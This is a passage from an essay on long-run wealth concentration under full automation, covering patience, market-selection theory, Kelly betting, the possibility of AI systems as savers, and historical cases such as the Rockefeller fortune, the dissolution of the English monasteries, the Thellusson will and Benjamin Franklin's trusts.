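Early spending still reduces future wealth. If the altruists in the example gave away 40 per cent of their fortune at the start, and all patient actors' wealth grew at the same rate afterwards, the altruists' final share would be about 6 per cent instead of 10. They might make up for this if they used the money to persuade others to share their values. A donor who persuades a rich family to adopt her aims has less wealth herself, but more wealth may be used for those aims overall.

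### Owners who never have enough

Actors can also avoid satiation without being altruistic. In the June 2026 conversation, Patel argued that evolution among AIs, or among firms that use them, would favour whatever grows. The winners would probably save more and have an insatiable demand for resources such as computing power. He already saw signs of this in Mark Zuckerberg, who keeps most of his wealth in Meta and lets the company build data centres, and in Elon Musk, who talks about launching cargo from the moon with electromagnetic catapults.

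Imas said he had no reason to expect an independent AI to prefer dealing with humans, but he thought the human preference for human company might last. People who want the company of others are more likely to find a partner and have children, so natural selection might preserve or even strengthen that desire. Trammell answered that this preference is separate from having endless uses for machines, such as exploring the universe, and that someone who prefers a human therapist can still have such uses. Only the endless uses give someone a reason to keep saving, so he expects people who have them to end up with most of the wealth.

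Imas's point about children is a stronger argument about which tastes would spread than about who would own wealth. Without wages, having more children only divides a family's fortune into smaller parts, so people who value human company could become a large majority and still own little. Trammell added that slow reproduction might not matter much in the long run if the owners could live forever, and Imas agreed that this would change much of his account.

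They also disagreed about why rich people accumulate. Imas said that the great industrialists of the past built libraries. He thought people mostly want wealth so that others will admire them, and that they buy things once they have it. Patel thought the industrialists gave their money away because they were dying and cared more about the game of accumulation than about their children. He added that a few owners devoted to accumulation would be enough to shape the whole economy, because their wealth would grow so much faster than everyone else's. Imas granted that someone who valued accumulation for its own sake would behave as Patel described, but said that preferences don't usually work that way. He said he had nothing to say about whether a few exceptions would be enough.

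Trammell thought very patient people already exist, and that they haven't taken over because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. He also listed reasons other than a love of money to keep accumulating wealth. People may compete for political or religious influence, in which case each needs more money as their rivals get richer. A utilitarian who wants to create as many happy beings as possible could use the energy of whole stars.

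A few exceptions could be enough, but the time they would need depends on how different they are. Someone who starts with a billionth of the world's wealth and grows it two percentage points a year faster than everyone else would take about 1,000 years to own half. In the second section's example, low curvature gave the less patient owner a lead of 17 points a year at a return of 30 per cent. With that lead, it would take about 120 years.

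However, satiation doesn't always slow the growth of an owner's fortune. Suppose a woman with $1 billion wants to spend $10 million a year and has no use for more. If she leaves the rest invested at a return of 5 per cent, she will have $9.4 billion after 50 years. A patient owner who discounts at 1 per cent, with a θ of 1, would have $7.1 billion. Trammell's argument is about people who decide how much to save with a purpose in mind. For people who have more than they want to spend, the outcome depends on whether they give the surplus away or leave it invested. Imas's remark about admiration is relevant because a society that admires donors will break up more fortunes than one that admires the richest people.

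### AI systems as savers

No one knows how AI systems that owned property would weigh the present against the future. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, uses a discount factor to set how much future rewards count. According to *Why wait?*, researchers mostly choose this number for computational convenience. The factor may not match the trained system's patience, because a system trained with a low one might still learn to pursue distant goals.

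In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard psychological questionnaire that offers a small payment now or a larger one later. The answers yield a number, k, which is lower for more patient respondents. The value of a payment is divided by 1 + k for a delay of one day, 1 + 2k for two days, and so on. People score about 0.013, while the models scored below 0.005, three to eight times lower. Yet even at 0.005, $100 a year away is worth only $35 now. Anyone who discounted the future that steeply when managing a fortune would soon spend it, so the questionnaire is a poor measure of patience with large, long-term investments.

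The answers were also unstable. In a second test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. The small model they studied most closely picked the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose sensibly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed over longer periods. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found similar inconsistency in choices between sums of up to about $85. Most of the models it tested, including several built to reason at length, didn't become steadily more willing to wait as waiting paid better.

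Some tests don't measure the model's own preferences. *EconEvals* (2025) asks a model to choose for a user between $100 now and another sum after a delay of up to five years. A good adviser might choose the money now because most users need it, but invest its own money quite differently.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) suggests a more regular pattern. It found that the choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, closely fit a hyperbola, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. The fit was better for larger models, though the analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent. People tend to discount rewards in the same way, which leads them to change their minds as a reward gets closer.

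An AI owner might divide the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1t when the payment is t years away. If it can have $100 in ten years or $140 in fifteen, it values these today at $50 and $56, so it plans to wait for the $140. Ten years later, the $100 is available immediately, while the $140 is still five years away and worth only $93 to it, so it takes the $100. If it foresaw this change, it would have the same reason as a human founder to restrict its own later choices.

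With a whole fortune to manage, however, the same owner could be a strong saver. It values a benefit one year away 9 per cent less than an immediate one, which looks very impatient. But if its θ is 1 and it always plans 1,000 years ahead, it gives the distant years so much combined weight that it spends only about 2.2 per cent of its wealth a year. At a return of 5 per cent, its fortune would grow, whereas we would predict that it shrinks if we used a single discount rate measured over short delays.

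Developers might also set an AI's patience deliberately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of their small model, which multiplied its odds of favouring long-term options over short-term ones by about 3.4. Adding the pattern more strongly degraded its writing. The method changed the model's written answers to questions, but no one has shown that it would change how an AI managed property for decades.

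If AIs did own property and their makers gave them different degrees of patience, competition would favour the ones that saved most, provided that each kept its preferences through copying and updates. Exact copying would also remove the source of impatience in Rogers's model, in which a mother discounts the future because her daughter shares only half her genes. With exact copies, his formula gives a discount rate of zero in a population of constant size. In a growing population, the discount rate equals the growth rate, because a copy made now is a larger fraction of the total than a copy made later. But developers replace their models with new versions rather than exact copies, and if each version's preferences differ unpredictably from the last, an AI owner, like a human one, can't rely on its heirs to share its patience.

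## Can better bets or more accurate beliefs outweigh patience?

An owner who saves most of her income can still fall behind if she invests it badly. Economists who study *market selection* ask which investors keep a share of total wealth in the long run. The idea began as an argument about business. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that firms prosper when they behave as though they were maximising profits, and tend to lose resources when they don't. Other economists applied this reasoning to investors, and expected those with poor forecasts to lose their money to those with good ones.

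### What a mistaken belief costs

Blume and Easley (2008) give a simple example in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. In each period either A or B happens, and investors can buy one security that pays out after A and another that pays out after B. With θ = 1, an investor does best to spend a fixed fraction of her wealth and split the rest according to her beliefs, so if she thinks A has a 60 per cent chance, she puts 60 per cent of her savings on A.

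Suppose the true chance of A is 50 per cent, and an equally patient investor knows this. Each time A happens, the mistaken investor's wealth rises by 20 per cent relative to his, because she put 60 per cent on A and he put 50. Each time B happens, it falls by 20 per cent. After one A and one B, her relative wealth is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times what it was, an average loss of about 2 per cent a period.

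In general, if an event has a true chance of p and an investor believes the chance is q, her error costs her on average

E = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

a period. Statisticians call this quantity relative entropy. In the example it is 0.0204.

An error therefore works like extra impatience. An investor keeps a share of wealth in the long run only if nobody else has a lower ρ + E, with both measured per period. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that accurate forecasters win among equally patient investors. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that discount factors and beliefs alone decide who survives if markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on every possible event, and total output stays within fixed limits. Curvature then has no effect on who survives, as in Becker's steady state.

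By this rule, an investor who discounts at 1 per cent a period but believes an event has a 60 per cent chance when the true chance is 50 per cent scores 3.04 per cent. She loses, very slowly, to an accurate investor who discounts at 3 per cent. The amount an error adds to her score rises roughly with the square of the error, so believing 55 per cent adds half a percentage point and believing 70 per cent adds almost nine.

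The harm from a mistaken belief also depends on how often people bet, because it builds up with each bet, while the effect of the discount rate builds up over calendar time. If the investor made the 60 per cent mistake every month, it would hurt her as much as adding 24 points to her yearly discount rate. If she made it once a decade, it would be like adding 0.2 points. Misjudging a rare event can also do harm. Putting the yearly chance of a crash at 0.1 per cent when it is 1 per cent is like adding about 1.4 points, and someone who bets as though a crash were impossible eventually loses everything.

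If the most patient investor is only slightly wrong, she can still end up with nearly all the wealth, even when other investors know the truth. Market prices will then settle on her beliefs and stay wrong. In the example, the price of each security is an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth, so once she owns nearly everything, prices reflect almost only her beliefs.

### Learning from mistakes

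These calculations assume that investors never learn. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) lets errors change over time. It compares two investors with the same preferences, one of whom always forecasts growth correctly. The other investor's share of spending shrinks to nothing only if the sum of her squared errors grows without limit. If she corrects herself quickly enough, the sum stays finite and she keeps a share for ever. Too much optimism in one decade doesn't cancel out too much pessimism in the next, because both add to the sum.

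*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) concludes that in markets where wealth compounds, slow learners lose even if everyone eventually learns the truth. According to Blume and Easley's survey, when investors update their beliefs by the rules of probability, someone who has to estimate one more unknown quantity than a rival falls behind roughly in proportion to the square root of time. The rival's lead therefore grows about tenfold between the 100th period and the 10,000th. By contrast, a gap of two percentage points in discount rates multiplies the more patient investor's lead by about seven every 100 periods. Patience therefore outweighs a rival's head start in learning if the patient investor eventually learns the truth, but it doesn't necessarily outweigh a rival's permanently better forecasts.

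### When the economy grows

Total output would not stay within fixed limits under full automation, at least at first. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied a growing economy and found that an investor survives only if she has the lowest *survival index*, which combines patience, accuracy and curvature. When investors hold fixed beliefs about growth, the index is

ρ + θg + ½(error/volatility)²,

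where g is the average growth rate of output, the error is the gap between believed and actual growth, and volatility is the usual size of the yearly swings around the average. The last term is the relative entropy for this kind of forecast. The first two are the return an investor would need to keep up with growth if nothing were uncertain.

Suppose growth averages 2 per cent with swings of 3 points, and one investor believes it averages 2.3. Her error adds half a point to her index. If she and an accurate investor start out equally rich, with the same discount rate and a θ of 1, she will typically take about 140 years to fall to half his wealth. Even then, she has better than one chance in four of being richer than him through luck. With a θ of 3, the typical decline takes three times as long. Yan's calibrations led him to call the process "excessively slow". It is slow because random swings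 hide small errors, which also makes it hard for the investor to notice that she is wrong. With a θ of 1, a one-point error would add 5.6 points to her index and typically halve her relative wealth in about 12 years.

Differences in curvature can easily outweigh errors when growth is fast. Suppose an accurate investor has a θ of 1.2, while a mistaken one has a θ of 1 and an error that adds 2 points to her index. Both discount at 1 per cent. At 2 per cent growth, the accurate investor has the lower index, 3.4 against 5. At 20 per cent growth, his index is 25 and hers is 23, so she ends up with nearly everything even though she never corrects her forecast. Yan likewise found that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate the market.

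Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, adds people who judge their spending against the economy's recent output. If everyone has the same θ, and it is above 1, the person who cares most about this comparison survives. As the standard rises, extra spending later becomes more valuable to her, so she saves more. He also finds that an investor who dismisses a useful public signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it far too much.

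The standard models use a single parameter, θ, for both how much an investor dislikes risk and how evenly she wants to spread her spending over time. Borovička (2011), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, separates the two, and accurate beliefs then lose much of their advantage. If everyone strongly dislikes risk, risky assets have to offer high returns to attract buyers. Optimists hold more of those assets, and if the dislike of risk is strong enough, they end up with the whole economy. If people are willing to postpone spending, optimists may also save more because they expect their portfolios to do well. In many cases both the accurate and the mistaken investor survive. Borovička considers the required preferences plausible, since economists already use similar ones to explain asset prices.

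### When people can't bet against a mistake

The accurate investor in the first example profits from the other investor's error because she can bet against it. Real investors often can't do this, because they can rarely bet against a private company and nobody sells a security that pays out if a particular forecast about 2100 proves wrong.

In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, two investors can put their savings into only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, but the other believes it triples their money. Both have a θ of ½, so a higher expected return makes them save more. The accurate investor saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Since they earn the same actual return, the optimist's wealth grows by half relative to hers every period. If they start with equal wealth, she has less than 2 per cent of their joint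 wealth after ten periods. If she could buy a security that paid out whenever the asset failed to triple, she would instead gain wealth at the optimist's expense.

How mistaken beliefs about returns affect saving depends on curvature, θ. When θ is above 1, people spend a larger fraction of their wealth if they expect a higher return, so a pessimist would save more than an accurate investor in the same market. When θ is exactly 1, the error doesn't affect saving. Average curvature in the survey cited earlier was well above 1, so a family that is pessimistic about future returns might end up richer in the long run than one with accurate beliefs.

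Patience doesn't guarantee survival in such markets either. In an example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, the only assets are money and one risky security, and a patient trader with correct beliefs loses everything. Tarek Coury and a co-author prove that, whatever the traders' discount factors, incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never approach the truth. The models don't show how often this would happen in practice, and Blume and Easley call their own example contrived.

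### The Kelly rule

Two investors who agree on every probability can still get very different results if they stake different amounts. In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much to stake on repeated bets to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. His rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth.

Take a bet that gains 100 per cent or loses 60 per cent of the stake with equal chances. On average it earns 20 per cent, so staking everything looks attractive. But one win and one loss turn $100 into 2 × 0.4 × $100 = $80. If an investor stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, the average growth of her wealth in log terms is

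½ ln(1 + f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.6f),

which is highest when f is one third.

| Share of wealth staked | Average log growth per bet | $1 million after 50 wins and 50 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −11.2% | $14 |
| 67% | 0% | $1 million |
| 33% (Kelly) | 3.2% | $25 million |
| 17% | 2.4% | $11 million |
| 0% | 0% | $1 million |

Gamblers who stake everything end up with an average of $83 trillion after 100 bets, but nearly all of that average comes from a few very lucky ones. If a Kelly investor and an all-in gambler bet on the same 100 coin tosses, the gambler has about a 1 in 300 chance of finishing ahead.

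A Kelly investor, who maximises the log of wealth, acts as though θ were 1. Someone with a θ of 2 would stake only about 16 per cent in this example. At equal saving rates, her caution lowers her growth by around 0.8 percentage points a bet compared with his. That is less than the two-point gap in spending if she spends 1 per cent of her wealth per bet and he spends 3 per cent, so she typically pulls ahead. She would fall behind him if she refused to bet at all, and no amount of saving could make up for staking everything.

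Trammell and Patel claim that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, and at least some people invest roughly as Kelly recommended, those people will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually. More exactly, for any share of the world's wealth below 100 per cent, the probability that Kelly-like investors own at least that share approaches 1 as time passes. If the rich have access to better investments, the winners are the Kelly-like investors who started out richest.

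Odds may not stay fixed once Kelly investors own most of the market, since their own trades set the prices. *Capital growth and survival strategies in a market with endogenous prices* (2021) shows that an investor can still follow a strategy that keeps her relative wealth growing as well as possible, however much of the market she owns, and that nobody else's wealth can outgrow hers in the long run. She still needs accurate probabilities. In Blume and Easley's version, the investor who would eventually own everything knows the true probabilities, bets in proportion to them and saves at least as much as anyone else.

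Equal saving rates are a strong condition. When people choose how much to save, an investor with high curvature may bet less than the Kelly amount and still survive because she compensates by saving more. This is why curvature can be irrelevant to survival in Blume and Easley's theorem even though it determines how people bet.

"Eventually" can also be a very long time when many people gamble. Suppose a million people stake everything on separate coin tosses while another million follow Kelly. After 100 bets, the luckiest gambler will probably own more than all the Kelly investors combined. After 1,000 bets, she will typically own far less than any one of them. Bradford DeLong and his co-authors argued in 1991 that reckless traders could gain wealth as a group, thanks to lucky survivors, even while almost all of them lost. Blume and Easley reply that any fixed number of such traders must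 eventually dwindle. In an automated economy, if lock-in came after a few dozen large bets, a lucky gambler could own most of the world by then.

Trammell and Patel advise people who care about their relative position to take unusually large risks if they aren't already among the richest. These people will probably go bust, but Trammell and Patel see no other way for them to catch up. Those who reach the top should save almost everything and balance growth against the danger of ruin.

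### Would AI advice make everyone equally skilled?

Trammell and Patel expect AI advice to make individual investing talent irrelevant, at least among people with equal budgets. If everyone then acted on the same accurate forecasts, the error term would be the same for everyone and drop out of the comparison. Who gained would then depend on discount rates and curvature. The advice wouldn't help people who ignored it. Differences in risk tolerance would also remain, so a faithful adviser would recommend smaller stakes to a client with a θ of 3 than to one with a θ of 1.

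Investors won't have equal budgets, however. Suppose the best advice costs $1 million a year and adds one percentage point to an investor's annual return. Only investors with more than $100 million would gain from buying it. After costs, it adds 0.9 points to the return on $1 billion and 0.99 points on $10 billion, so the advantage of a larger fortune soon levels off among the very rich. It wouldn't level off if spending more on computing power kept improving forecasts. Small investors could also share the cost through a fund, if the fund could buy the same assets.

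Trammell and Patel think private knowledge might give some firms an advantage at first. For example, an automated version of the trading firm Jane Street might get more out of the same AI than an outsider would. They think this advantage would fade as the world changed. They compare such firms to the Knights Templar, who were big investors in their day but would be unlikely to use AI unusually well now.

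Market prices partly protect people who can't afford advice. When well-informed investors trade, their knowledge affects prices, and others can learn from those prices for free. Emanuela Sciubba showed in 2005 that uninformed traders can survive if informed traders must pay for their information. This protection works only where trades set public prices, so it would help less if the best investments stayed private.

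Even with excellent advice, luck would still matter, because some of the largest bets come only once. Suppose two equally rich investors with a θ of 1 can bet on whether full automation will arrive by a certain date. One thinks the chance is 50 per cent and the other 5 per cent. The first ends up ten times as rich as the second if it arrives, and the second ends up 1.9 times as rich as the first if it doesn't. An investor whose discount rate was two percentage points lower than another's would need about 115 years to build a tenfold lead. More accurate investors reliably come out ahead only over many bets, and nobody could tell from this one whether the winner had forecast well or been lucky.

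## Why have patient families and institutions not taken over already?

Patient people tend to be somewhat richer than impatient people, but no family, church or foundation has gained a large share of the world's wealth by reinvesting its returns. Most great fortunes lost ground to spending, taxes, heirs and bad investments, and governments broke up several that lasted. Full automation would weaken some of these obstacles but not others, so past failures are only a partial guide to the future.

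### Are patient people richer today?

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link people's choices in an experiment to their tax records. For *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at the age of seven, and 3,620 completed an online experiment. In each of five questions, participants had ten blocks of points, worth about $4 each, due to be paid in eight weeks. They could postpone any of the blocks by another eight weeks to get between 5 and 25 per cent more. They knew that one of their choices, picked at random, would determine their actual payment. The researchers measured each person's patience by how many blocks she postponed.

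From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third of people ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth for their age than the least patient third. In 2015, the gap between the two ends of the patience scale was 11.4 percentiles, or about $33,000. Education predicted wealth about as well as patience did, and parental wealth predicted it about twice as well, even halfway through life.

The gap of 11 percentiles in wealth between the most and least patient Danes still leaves a lot of overlap. Patience alone explains about 1 per cent of the variation in wealth ranks, so knowing how patient a Dane is barely helps predict how rich she is.

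Nobody can assign patience at random, so the experiment can't show that patience caused the gap. The gap might exist because patient people earn more or have richer parents. Epper and colleagues controlled for 70 variables, including education, income, school grades, parents' wealth and attitudes to risk, and the gap shrank only to 8.5 percentiles. They take this as suggestive evidence that patient people are richer partly because they save more.

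Wealth might also make people patient. One test of this uses a 1973 survey that asked 2,548 Danes aged 18 to 21 to choose between three jobs. One paid an average salary from the start, one paid little for two years and then a lot, and one paid very little for four years and then even more. Around three decades later, those who had chosen the third job ranked 7 to 8 percentiles higher in wealth than those who had chosen the first. Money they made in middle age can't have influenced their choice at around 20. But a comfortable childhood could have made them both more patient and richer, and controlling for education, income and earlier wealth reduced the gap to 3.2 percentiles.

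Patience made no detectable difference among people with less than a month's income in liquid savings. That fits Becker's economy, where impatient people all end up with nothing, however impatient they are. The gap between the most and least patient was largest near the top of the wealth distribution, and at the 95th percentile it was about three times the average gap. If patience matters most among people who already own a lot, it could matter more in an economy where all income comes from ownership. But the participants were about 37 years old on average, and the study followed their wealth for only 15 years, so it can't show whether such gaps persist after wealth is inherited.

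The experiment also doesn't supply discount rates for the growth formula. The average participant appeared to discount at 39 to 51 per cent a year, depending on the method, which is far too high to describe how most people manage their savings. Each additional percentage point was associated with only $110 to $140 less wealth, so a two-point gap would predict a difference of less than $300. In the linear economy with θ = 1, the same gap would make the more patient of two equally rich people 49 per cent richer than the other within 20 years. The participants' choices seem to rank them roughly correctly by patience, but not to measure the preference that governs how they save over a lifetime.

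Economists have also estimated how much people would have to differ in patience to produce the inequality we see. In Krusell and Smith's 1998 simulations, households had discount rates of roughly 3, 4 or 6 per cent, which changed about once in a lifetime. The richest 1 per cent held 24 per cent of all wealth, compared with 3 per cent when everyone was equally patient and about 30 per cent in the United States at the time. Carroll, Slacalek and colleagues used a more realistic model of how incomes change in *The distribution of wealth and the marginal propensity to consume* (2017), and found that modest differences in preferences or beliefs were enough to match American wealth inequality.

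These models show that small differences in patience would be enough, but not that they are the cause. Carroll and colleagues' result covers beliefs as well as preferences, so we can't tell from a good fit whether a household is patient or merely expects something different about the future.

Evidence that the rich save more has a similar weakness. In 2004, the economists Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes found that Americans with higher lifetime incomes save a larger fraction of their income. That is enough to make inequality persist, but it doesn't show that the rich are more patient. They may save more because they want to provide for their heirs or because they already have most of what they want to buy.

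### Did patience spread through larger families?

Real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates fell from 11 or 12 per cent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 per cent today. The return on English land fell from about 10 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent over a similar period. Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, argue that the population became more patient because patient people had more children.

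The argument starts from the Ramsey rule. With θ = 1, the interest rate equals the discount rate plus the growth rate of spending. Growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose, which should have pushed interest rates up. They fell instead, and the obvious candidate for the cause is a fall in the discount rate.

In their model, raising children is a form of saving. Parents give up some spending now and care about how their descendants will live later, so patient parents have larger families. Children inherit their parents' patience. If one dynasty's discount rate is a percentage point lower than another's, its relative size compounds as wealth does, growing by 28 per cent in each 25-year generation and about 1,100-fold over 700 years.

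Stefanski and Trew set the spread of patience in their model to match surveys and experiments from recent decades, then worked backwards. In the model, almost nobody has a discount rate below about 6 per cent in 1300, but about half the population does by 1900. The interest rate falls by nine percentage points, close to the average fall of nearly eleven in the data. If everyone in the model has the same patience, the rate falls by less than two points.

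In a fuller version that includes the growth of population and productivity since 1750, the interest rate falls by more than six percentage points when people differ in patience and rises by more than two when they don't. Selection for patience accounts for between 53 and 116 per cent of the historical decline in interest rates, depending on the version and on how the decline is measured.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that patient people have more children. An earlier draft of *Patience Breeds Interest* (Stefanski and Trew, 2019) acknowledges that evidence for it is limited. Stefanski and Trew found the pattern in a German survey in which people rated their own patience from 0 to 10, and studies in Bangladesh and India offer some support. None of this evidence covers medieval Europe.

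The starting population is also a guess. Nobody measured patience in 1300, and selection in the model is so strong that the most common families of that time, whose impatience is supposed to explain medieval interest rates, would have almost vanished by now. In an example from the 2019 draft, two dynasties have discount rates of about 12 and 3 per cent a year, and their relative size changes by a factor of 10²⁸ in 700 years. The result therefore depends on the mathematical shape that Stefanski and Trew assume for the starting distribution of patience.

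Lenders in the fourteenth century may also have charged more because borrowers were more likely to default. Stefanski and Trew reply that the interest rates come from the leading financial power in each period, such as Genoa and later Britain, and that English land was about as safe in the Middle Ages as it is now. That makes default a less likely explanation, though lending to the safest borrower in 1350 could still have been much riskier than lending to the safest borrower today.

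If the model is right, patient families did take over, but as a large part of the population instead of a few rich families. In the model, patient parents have many children and divide their capital equally among them, which spreads it out. They have a financial reason to have many children because each one will earn a wage. Full automation would remove that reason, so patient families might build larger fortunes instead of having more children.

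### What happened to the fortunes of 1900

A family with $100 million in 1900, about $4 billion in today's money, was among the richest in the world. American shares have since returned around 6.5 per cent a year after inflation. If the family had put its fortune in these shares, reinvested every dividend and paid no tax, it would now have about $10.5 trillion, far more than any family has.

The table shows the usual losses applied to this imaginary fortune one at a time. The assumptions are round numbers chosen for illustration, not figures from a real family's accounts. The last column measures losses proportionally, so anything that halves the fortune counts the same whether it happens early or late.

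| Loss | Assumption | Fortune today | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% a year for 125 years | $10.5 trillion | – |
| No foreknowledge that America would do best | Return falls to 5% | $1.8 trillion | 14% |
| Fees and poor choice of investments | 1 point a year | $540 billion | 9% |
| Taxes on investment income | 1 point a year | $160 billion | 9% |
| Family spending | 2% of wealth a year | $14 billion | 19% |
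| Estate taxes | 40% at each of four deaths | $1.8 billion | 16% |
| Division among heirs | Three children each, for four generations | $22 million per heir | 34% |

None of these losses is extreme, but together they turn one of the world's largest fortunes into 81 comfortable inheritances. Yearly spending reduces the family's total wealth more than any other loss. If the family had spent 1 per cent a year instead of 2, it would have more than three times as much, a large gain from a small difference in patience. But the family's other losses make this gain easy to miss.

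The historical record looks similar. John D. Rockefeller was worth about $900 million in 1913, or $30 billion in today's money. In recent years *Forbes* has put his family's wealth at around $10 billion, shared by about 200 people. The family's total wealth has therefore shrunk by about 1 per cent a year after inflation. Some of this decline was deliberate, because Rockefeller gave away more than $500 million, and part of that money still funds purposes he chose.

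The Vanderbilts did worse. Cornelius Vanderbilt left about $100 million in 1877, nearly all of it to one son, who roughly doubled it in eight years. The next generations divided the money and spent it on mansions. When 120 of his descendants met in 1973, reportedly none of them was a millionaire.

Not every rich family of 1900 could have reached the top of the table. The world's private wealth is roughly $500 trillion, so about 280 families with $1.8 trillion each would own all of it. Long before they owned that much, their saving would have pushed returns down, as in Becker's model. Returns stayed high for the last century's savers partly because there were so few of them.

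### Which losses would AI reduce?

Losses from bad investment are the most likely to disappear, and many already have. In 1900, railways made up more than half the value of the American stock market, and there was no cheap way to own a little of everything. The first index fund for ordinary investors opened in 1976. Index funds buy the whole market for a very small fee, so a patient family no longer needs skill to earn the average return. Good AI advice would help with the assets that index funds can't buy. Neither index funds nor AI advice would have saved an investor who held only Russian shares before the 1917 revolution, when shareholders lost everything.

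Spending is harder to predict. At a return of 30 per cent, a family that spent 2 per cent of its wealth each year would hardly notice the cost, but it would fall behind owners who spent less just as fast as it does today. Automation would weaken this effect only if it changed how much owners spend relative to each other.

Dividing a fortune among heirs can weaken a family's power in two ways. Each division puts part of the money under the control of someone who may be less patient than the founder. It also leaves each heir with a smaller share, although 81 cousins who kept their money in one fund would be as powerful together as a single owner. If each heir has three children every 30 years, the family's wealth has to grow by 3.7 per cent a year just to leave each heir as rich as the founder. That is difficult when investments return 5 per cent a year and easy when they return 30 per cent.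 Even at the higher return, each heir's share of the world's wealth would fall by two thirds in a generation unless the family saved more than other owners.

Longer lives would do more to keep fortunes together. If the founder in the table were still alive, with the same spending and the same income taxes, nobody would have paid estate tax or divided the money. One person would have $14 billion, over 600 times as much as each of the 81 heirs.

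Old families have also lost their places to newcomers. Andrew Carnegie, a weaver's son, worked in a cotton mill at 13 and became one of the richest men in the world. Christiano argued that no patient family could buy up the next generation's talent in advance. Trammell told Patel that no supply chain is yet fully automated. Even for computers and electronics in the United States, about half the value comes from labour, counting what went into the parts and machines. Newcomers' talent therefore still helps keep old families from taking over, but full automation would weaken this check more than any other. If a new firm needed only capital, a poor newcomer with a good idea would have to persuade an owner of capital to back it, and the owner could keep most of the profit.

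### Institutions that didn't die

Churches avoided most of the losses in the table. They had no heirs, paid few taxes and could last for centuries. But a feudal lord collected payments when a tenant died and took control of the land if the heir was a child. A monastery never died or left a child in charge, so a lord who let one acquire land lost that income for good. Edward I of England restricted transfers of land to the Church in 1279 with a statute of *mortmain*, a French term meaning "dead hand". The Crown then sold exemptions, so church property kept growing, though more slowly.

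By the 1530s, English monasteries held perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the country's land. They had acquired it largely through gifts, and they spent most of their rents on monks, buildings and guests rather than saving them. Still, they kept their land for centuries. Henry VIII had their income surveyed in 1535 and closed all of them, about 800 houses, between 1536 and 1540. By his death in 1547, the Crown had sold or given away most of the land, partly to pay for wars. Much of it went to gentry and nobles, who then had good reason to oppose giving it back.

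Other rulers did much the same. In 845 the Chinese emperor Wuzong closed more than 4,600 Buddhist monasteries, took their land and sent some 260,000 monks and nuns back to ordinary life, where they owed tax. Philip IV of France owed money to the Knights Templar when he had them arrested in 1307, and the pope dissolved the order five years later.

Seizure stops accumulation only if rulers choose their targets by wealth. Suppose every old institution faced the same 1 per cent yearly chance of losing everything, and the survivors grew by 3 per cent a year. After 300 years only one in twenty would be left, but each would be about 7,000 times as rich as when it started, and together they would still be far richer than the original group. A random risk therefore slows patient institutions without stopping them. If the risk rises with wealth, however, it can limit how rich they become. Henry, Wuzong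 and Philip all targeted rich institutions.

AI could raise or lower the risk of seizure. A government with capable AI could trace hidden assets and seize them without first winning the support of local elites. But owners might protect their property with automated security or spread it over many countries, options that English monasteries didn't have.

### Laws against endless saving

English law also limited how long people could tie up private fortunes. Under the rule against perpetuities, which judges developed from the seventeenth century onwards, a trust had to settle who would finally own its property no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. A founder could still tie up money for a long time by naming enough young relatives.

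Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, used this freedom to the full. He left most of his fortune, more than £600,000, to trustees who were to reinvest the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. His living family would get almost none of it. The relatives sued, but the courts upheld the will. Alarmed at how large such funds might become, Parliament passed the Accumulations Act in 1800, which limited most future trusts to reinvesting their income for about 21 years after the founder's death. A trust could last longer, but after that period it had to pay out its income, so it would stop growing.

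The Act didn't apply to Thellusson's own will, so his trust shows what could happen without it. At 4 per cent a year, £600,000 would have grown to about £6 million by 1856, when the last of the named descendants died. That was roughly 1 per cent of Britain's yearly income, which would have been an enormous private fortune but not much of a threat to the state. In fact, the heirs received little more than Thellusson had left, because decades of legal costs and poor management had used up most of the returns.

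Benjamin Franklin tried something similar on a smaller scale. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5 per cent to young married craftsmen. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the rest to grow for another century, by which time it would reach about £4.1 million, or $18 million at the exchange rate of 1790. In 1990 Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million.

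Both funds survived for two centuries, and both cities carried out much of what Franklin wanted, so a patient plan can long outlive its author. The funds fell short because some borrowers didn't repay and because the craftsmen he had in mind became scarce as factories replaced workshops. The gap between the two cities' funds shows how sensitive such plans are to management. A difference in annual growth of less than half a percentage point can make one fund more than twice as large as another after 200 years.

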